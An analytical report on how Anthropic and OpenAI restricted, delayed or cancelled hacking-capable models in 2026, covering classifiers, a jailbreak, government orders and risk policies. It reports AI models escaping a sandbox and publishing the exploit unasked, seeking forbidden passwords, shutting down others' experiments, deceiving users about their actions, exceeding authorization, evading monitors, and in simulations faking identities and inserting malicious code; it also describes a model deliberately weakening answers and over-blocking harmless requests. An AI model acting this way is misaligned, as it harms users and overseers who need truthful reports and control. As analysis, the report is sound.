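Anthropic monitored the partners with automated detectors for three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; risky ones that defenders sometimes need, such as writing exploits; and everyday work, such as searching for flaws. The detectors did not block anything, because blocking would have interfered with the partners' work. Anthropic relied on its choice of partners, much as OpenAI had with Voice Engine. Anthropic planned to block the first kind of use, and most of the second, in any similar model it released to everyone.

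The restriction did not address risks inside Anthropic, where staff used the model heavily. In one test, a user simulated by a researcher told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for passwords they were not supposed to have, and one shut down colleagues' experiments along with the one it had been told to stop. Anthropic reported that all the serious incidents involved versions from before its most effective training. It judged the risk from the model acting against its makers' wishes to be very low, but higher than for any earlier model.

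### The evidence that Mythos Preview could hack

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
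- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem
- several flaws in Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine

These examples are the most persuasive because other people had to confirm the flaws to fix them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its description of the flaw. Once a flaw is fixed, the company can reveal the description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match would prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April, but until then outsiders had to take most of the thousands of flaws on trust.

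The system card contains more systematic tests, including some by outside organizations that tried an early version.

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 35 problems from hacking contests | Solved every problem on all 10 attempts | Anthropic now considers the test too easy |
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | 83% | 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Writing exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser | Reliable, using four different flaws | Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably |
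| Attacking a simulated company network (outside test) | Completed | No earlier frontier model had done it; an expert would need over 10 hours |
| Attacking a simulated industrial control network (outside test) | Failed | |
| Escaping from a well-configured, up-to-date sealed environment (outside test) | Found no new exploits | |

The Firefox result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic removed some of the browser's normal defenses and gave the model a list of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed them.

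The simulated networks were also easier to attack than those of a well-run company. They had outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody was watching for intruders. The outside testers concluded that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish on its own. They also thought it would have done better with a larger budget for each attempt.

### How outside experts judged it

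The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up from earlier models at a time when such abilities were already improving quickly. The largest gains were in multi-step attacks. However, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

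Some of these limits did not last long. The institute tested a newer version in May. That version completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone who had judged the model safe to release in April because of these limits would have had to reconsider about five weeks later.

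The institute's figures also suggest that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the announcement implied. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

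The simulated attacks measure whether a model can work through a network using familiar weaknesses, so they don't directly test Anthropic's main concern, which was a model that finds weaknesses nobody knew about. A criminal who has a zero-day in a popular browser can do a great deal of damage without an AI that runs the whole attack. The repaired flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are better evidence on this concern, and they support Anthropic's case for caution, but they don't show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of models already on sale.

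### A decision that no written rule required

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had adopted a new version of the policy in February, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under that version.

Under that policy, Anthropic examined the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from models acting against their makers' intentions, and from AI that automates research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It wrote that the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. It covered hacking in a separate part of the card. Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to the public without breaking its own rules.

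The company's leaders therefore restricted the model on their own judgment. They deserve some credit for this, because a developer that followed only the letter of its policy might have released the model. Mowshowitz expects companies to treat plainly risky models this way.

It also made the decision hard to check. There was no published level of hacking ability that Mythos Preview had crossed, so outsiders could not say whether a slightly weaker model would have been acceptable. No rule prevented Anthropic from changing its mind, either. The company said it was waiting for safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous requests, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It did not say how well they had to work.

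OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has thresholds for hacking, so GPT-5.6 could be assessed against the Critical threshold. However, the US government soon showed that a model can be held back without reaching that threshold.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Because no rule had forced Anthropic to restrict the model, critics looked for another motive. The main rival explanation is that the company lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone.

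Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the company's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve Mythos reliably. A month after the launch, Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) said this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's service problems became widely known and outside analysis suggested the model might be less dangerous than advertised.

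Amodei denied that capacity was the reason, and Anthropic said that it had acted purely for safety. But a leaked Anthropic draft makes it hard to accept that safety was the only reason. In the draft, quoted by The Information, Anthropic described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to run, and wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release." Nobody had yet accused the company of hiding a shortage, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. In the April announcement, Anthropic mentioned only the need for better safeguards.

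Later events also fit a shortage of computing power. Parekh recounts in *AI* that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing power of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. About a month later, it offered the public a Mythos-class model at less than half the price it had set for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model had become cheaper to run.

A shortage does not explain the form the restriction took, however. A company with too few servers can charge more, set strict usage limits or open a waiting list. It doesn't need to forbid customers from using the model for anything except cybersecurity, or to choose customers because they maintain operating systems and browsers. Anthropic rationed its public model, Fable 5, in the ordinary way. When it restored the model on July 1, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after July 7 they had to use separate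 credits.

The June launch is the strongest evidence against the capacity explanation. Anthropic sold one version of its new model to everyone and kept another for approved organizations. The two versions differed in their safeguards but ran on the same underlying model, so the restricted one would not have needed noticeably more computing power per request.

Both the shortage and the concern about hacking therefore probably delayed a general release in April. The shortage might have done so even if the model had been harmless, and Anthropic should have mentioned it. But the company had also written down a serious concern about hacking before the announcement. By June, of the two causes, only that concern could explain who was allowed to use which version.

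### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for approved users

Anthropic eased the restriction on June 9, 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 passed requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as well as requests from customers trying to use its answers to train a rival model. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. ITPro reported that organizations with Mythos Preview could upgrade to it.

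Mythos Preview never became generally available, but Amodei counts the period from February, when Anthropic first had a model of this class, to June as a four-month delay for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he listed the delay among decisions that had hurt the company commercially. Four months is a reasonable measure of how long the public waited for this level of ability, but it includes about six weeks before the announcement when Anthropic was still testing the model and improving its training.

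Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them.

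The most important safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering if a request or reply looks dangerous. Users try to get past such safeguards with *jailbreaks*, requests phrased in unusual ways. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic said somebody probably would eventually.

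To allow for this, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a minor jailbreak will usually get answers only to the harmless requests inside the margin, not to anything that would help an attacker. A wider margin makes the model safer but also makes it refuse honest programmers more often. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

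The company reported early on that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, with no handoff to Opus. Penn acknowledged to Fortune that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. These blocks mainly affected people doing security work or biology, so an average over all sessions understates the effect on them.

Another limit drew more criticism because customers could not see it. When someone asked for help with certain AI development work, such as building systems to train large models, Fable 5 still answered but gave a deliberately weakened response. By contrast, users were told when Fable 5 handed over a request about hacking or biology. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed the weakened responses in the system card and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that customers should either get what they ask for or be told that they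 won't.

Anthropic has kept this division since June. Later versions of Fable and Mythos are also pairs built on the same model, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The division began as an emergency measure for one model, but it is now Anthropic's permanent way of selling the strongest hacking abilities only to customers it has checked.

In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the partners in Project Glasswing had a head start of about six months, long enough to make useful repairs to software but too short to replace all the old systems that nobody maintains.

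### The export-control order of June 12

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the government intervened. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the model's safeguards that led it to identify flaws in software, and Amazon had told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026).

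The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning and was given 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

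The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details in its letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no developer could release a new model if the government applied that standard to all of them. Anthropic accepted that a government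 should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a law with clear, fair and open procedures, and to base its decisions on technical facts.

The public technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company later tested the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all three could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

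Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted to make its product available again. It also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government has not published its own analysis of the Amazon finding. It may have had other intelligence, or it may have worried less about this jailbreak than about what the next one would reveal.

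The order may also have been politically motivated. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract, which had made some officials more hostile to it. Nolan also describes growing unease in the security agencies as Anthropic gave Mythos to more companies. Only this unease has to do with safety, and outsiders could not tell from the order which motive was behind it.

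The government's order also cut off Mythos 5, which made little sense as a safety measure. The weakness Amazon had found was in the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, and companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for at least two weeks.

### How Anthropic got its models back

The government let Anthropic restore access in steps. On June 26 it allowed more than 100 US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer. The Commerce Department removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

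In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Since weaker models could do the same things without a jailbreak, it probably inconvenienced programmers more than it hindered attackers.

Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more. The company will let officials test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to such commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s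 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion, because other models could do the same. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on June 12.

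### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

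A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. This is some evidence that the earlier action against Anthropic was more than a political quarrel, since the administration was also wary of OpenAI, with which it had a better relationship. Still, it made a request of OpenAI, whereas it had given Anthropic an order.

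President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 telling agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models. Officials were still setting up that system while making decisions about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had been showing them for about a month.

OpenAI announced the limited preview on June 26, the same day that the government partly restored Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model gradually, but had not expected government approval of each customer or a limit of around 20 partners.

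OpenAI went along with the request but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Altman told staff that cooperating was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

As Fortune (2026) pointed out, OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government switch off a competitor's best models at the end of a working day and could guess what might follow a refusal.

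Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 versions, did not reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the level that requires the strictest treatment under OpenAI's framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text.

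OpenAI had also prepared safeguards much like those on Fable 5. Classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them, and could pause a risky one while a larger model reviewed the conversation. The company had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI wrote that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. It also wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. OpenAI would probably have staged the launch in some form anyway, but the tight limit and the approval of each customer came from the government.

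CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and the Commerce Department then approved a public launch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The preview had lasted 13 days.

Neither the government nor OpenAI explained what the extra tests had found. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the model before the public launch, and the company did not answer its questions (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). Anthropic's users know that the June order led to a new classifier, but GPT-5.6's extra 13 days may have led to a fix or may only have reassured officials that the model was ready when OpenAI first wanted to release it.

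## Delaying and cancelling under a written risk policy: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-5.6 did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, so the tight limits on its release came from the government rather than OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached the threshold. OpenAI slowed work on the model in August 2026, added safeguards and released it on September 3. On September 28, the company announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in safety tests.

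A written threshold should make decisions to delay or withhold a model depend less on what a company wants at the time. Anthropic had no such threshold to apply when it restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking ability. OpenAI had one for Astra, so the Astra case is a good test of how much a written rule determines the decision.

### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

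- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

A Critical model is dangerous even before release, because someone could steal it or the model could attack OpenAI's computers. Under the framework, OpenAI must therefore "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

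An internal committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results. It recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, so nobody outside OpenAI has a vote. The group weighs test scores together with all the other evidence, so the scores alone don't determine the decision.

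The rule was also incomplete, because OpenAI's 2025 framework gave examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The length of a halt would therefore depend on how quickly OpenAI could write its own standard and meet it.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not rely on this exception in its public explanations of the Astra release.

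### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had faced the same problem in February 2026 and gone further by dropping a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outran its required safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. On this view, a careful developer that stops lets less careful ones set the pace and can no longer study the most powerful models. The new policy relies more on regular public reports about risk. Anthropic would still consider a delay, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

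Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that raises alarm. A simpler objection is that a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company's business. If a company drops the commitment as competition increases, outsiders cannot rely on its other promises under the same pressure.

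The two companies' positions were far apart by August. OpenAI said it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This gives some support to Kaplan's premise, since one leading developer slowed down and its main rival did not follow. But OpenAI's pauses were short and partial, and it still released a frontier model within a month. OpenAI could evidently slow down for a few weeks without leaving the race, but Kaplan was arguing against an indefinite pause, which would demand more of a developer.

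### GPT-6 Astra from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI slowed its work because Astra might be Critical, and also because OpenAI agents taking a hacking test earlier in the summer had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
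| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Described the two-week pause, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Said that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
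| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra to a first group of organizations |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion the night before the August 7 announcement, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI ordered stricter isolation for the computers running Astra, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Work that did not yet meet the new rules had to stop.

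Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. Four months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for a similar reason, but its staff kept using the model heavily, whereas OpenAI also restricted Astra inside the company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) mostly describes steps the company had already taken. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide what could resume.

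OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer rewards good results. This stage is risky when the model can hack, because it often has tools and can earn a reward by cheating. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the training it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model used tools. By August 18 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely serious violation and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

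The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back may have delayed a later model but probably did not delay GPT-6 Astra.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI never completely halted Astra's development. Some training and testing continued under the new security rules, and safety work was set to resume first. The framework ties a "halt" to a model that has reached Critical, and until September 1 OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. By the time it formally placed Astra at that level, it had built the safeguards it considered necessary, so it no longer had a reason to halt.

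This can be seen as a weakness in the rule, because a company that delays its formal finding until the safeguards are ready will never have to stop. OpenAI also used a single post to set out the protections that a Critical model needs, say that Astra was such a model, and conclude that it was safe enough to release. On August 18 the company had still been promising to revise the framework. Outsiders had no settled standard for judging the safeguards before the company announced that they were sufficient.

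On the other hand, OpenAI restricted its own researchers on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it was sure. It was right not to wait for firm evidence, because the suspected ability was dangerous. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had still not said what Critical safeguards were when the first Critical model arrived, although it had known since at least April 2025 that it would need to.

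### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also discovered two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

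Experts then directed tests on well-defended software. Astra built a complete browser attack that, when someone opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws it found in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The browser attack was a clear advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found flaws in browsers but had not built a complete attack by itself.

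An outside assessment by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, was a little more cautious. Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's individual challenges in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all of the challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. Astra succeeded in 52% of the challenges on avoiding detection, and Sol in 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that people could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that it did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

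This seems to conflict with the Critical definition, which is about well-defended systems. The testers may have set different targets or given the model different tools and amounts of time, and a failure in one set of tests does not invalidate a success in another. OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the first condition refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI could probably have argued for High. It instead accepted the stricter classification and the obligations that came with it.

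### The safeguards that were new at release

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without anyone asking it to. Its protections against misuse were mostly improvements on those for GPT-5.6, which already had classifiers and automated searches for jailbreaks. The main change was in the model's training. On a set of jailbreaks meant to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers provide a second barrier against requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also made Astra refuse more requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk, and began looking for signs of misuse across a user's separate conversations.

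The protections against the second danger were newer. OpenAI had built a system to monitor its own staff's use of Astra, and now applied a similar one to customers. Whenever Astra uses tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized activity and can stop the model. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user can then review the action and decide whether to continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent had been running for a long time.

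Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and added alignment tests that a version of Astra must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that passes still goes through an initial period of restricted use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did and could sometimes avoid the monitors when researchers told it to try.

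OpenAI also restricted who could use the model's full hacking ability. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos.

### Did the threshold delay the launch or only set its terms?

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release during this time while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It does not say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so nobody outside the company can work out how long the delay was.

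The US government's review could instead explain at least part of the wait. OpenAI took part in the voluntary system of early access, which can last up to 30 days, and on September 2 Altman called the review of Astra a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A review of about this length could have kept Astra off the market until early September even if OpenAI had needed no new safeguards. But the two causes partly overlap, because officials wanted to examine models with hacking ability like Astra's.

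The threshold clearly set the terms of the launch. OpenAI linked the monitoring of customers' agents, the limits on advanced hacking help and the security rules for its own staff to Astra's level of ability. The threshold probably also delayed the launch, because OpenAI had to build and test these protections and paused internal use of the model to do so. The public record supports a delay of a few weeks at most. The two-week training pause is not good evidence that the threshold caused a longer delay, because OpenAI paused training in response to the Hugging Face incident.

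### OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

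Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did poorly on alignment tests and, in particular, was more prone than earlier models to deception, such as giving a false account of its own actions. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*, continuing with a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

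Each fault makes the other more serious. If an agent goes beyond its instructions but reports honestly what it did, the user can repair the damage, but if it also misreports its actions, the user may not know that anything needs repairing. A model with strong hacking ability could do much more damage this way than an ordinary chatbot, because it can get past barriers that would normally stop an unauthorized action.

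OpenAI published no test scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen behind its predecessor, how often it had acted without permission, or what score would have been good enough. OpenAI described the kind of fault much more specifically than Altman had in 2025, when he cited "high-risk areas" in postponing the open-weight model. But it published less evidence than it had about GPT-6 Astra, which it was releasing.

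Some news outlets called the decision a delay and others a cancellation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a finished version. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), however, it intended to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, which developers then shape with further training, so OpenAI kept most of the work behind the cancelled version. For customers, the effect was closer to a delay, since they could expect another version built on the same base.

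### Did the written policy require the cancellation?

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a model's abilities. It has none for dishonesty or exceeding instructions, so it covers the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior only indirectly. When a model has dangerous hacking ability, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself causing severe harm. One way to show that it has them is to demonstrate that the model reliably follows instructions. OpenAI's examples of evidence against this include a model trying to escape from a sealed environment and lying to a user.

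As a direct successor, GPT-6.1 Astra was probably about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. If so, its faults weakened part of the case that OpenAI needed to make for releasing it. OpenAI had also written on August 18 that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The decision was consistent with both documents. But neither contains a score below which OpenAI must withdraw a model, so outsiders could not see the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. The framework would also have allowed the company to rely more heavily on monitoring instead of withdrawing the model.

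OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in less than a month, even though it crossed the most serious threshold in the framework. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which crossed no new published threshold, as far as OpenAI said. The difference was reasonable because many of the safeguards depend on the model's cooperation, so a capable model is harder to contain if it is less trustworthy. OpenAI believed it could contain GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with refusals, monitoring and restricted access, and it considered the model better behaved than its predecessor.

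### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The tests did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release to see whether the model would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a hacking test, as other AI agents had done that summer. It was especially interested in *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that many other programs use, to reach everyone who installs it. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

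The model invented identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem. It also tried to add malicious code to open-source projects. All of this took place in a simulation, with other AI models simulating the websites and the people. AISI had also turned off the classifiers meant to block such actions, to see what the model would try without them. The results therefore measure the model's tendencies, not how often a customer's agent would succeed in an attack.

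They are still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built a test that gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and let them cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. But AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra worse than Sol on supply-chain attacks.

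Both results could be correct. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to respect security restrictions, and its test was closely based on an incident that the company was determined not to repeat. The model may have learned to avoid that kind of cheating without learning to avoid a different kind of attack. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to explain how the test related to the model's training. It also added a warning, which the British results support, that finding no failures in its tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

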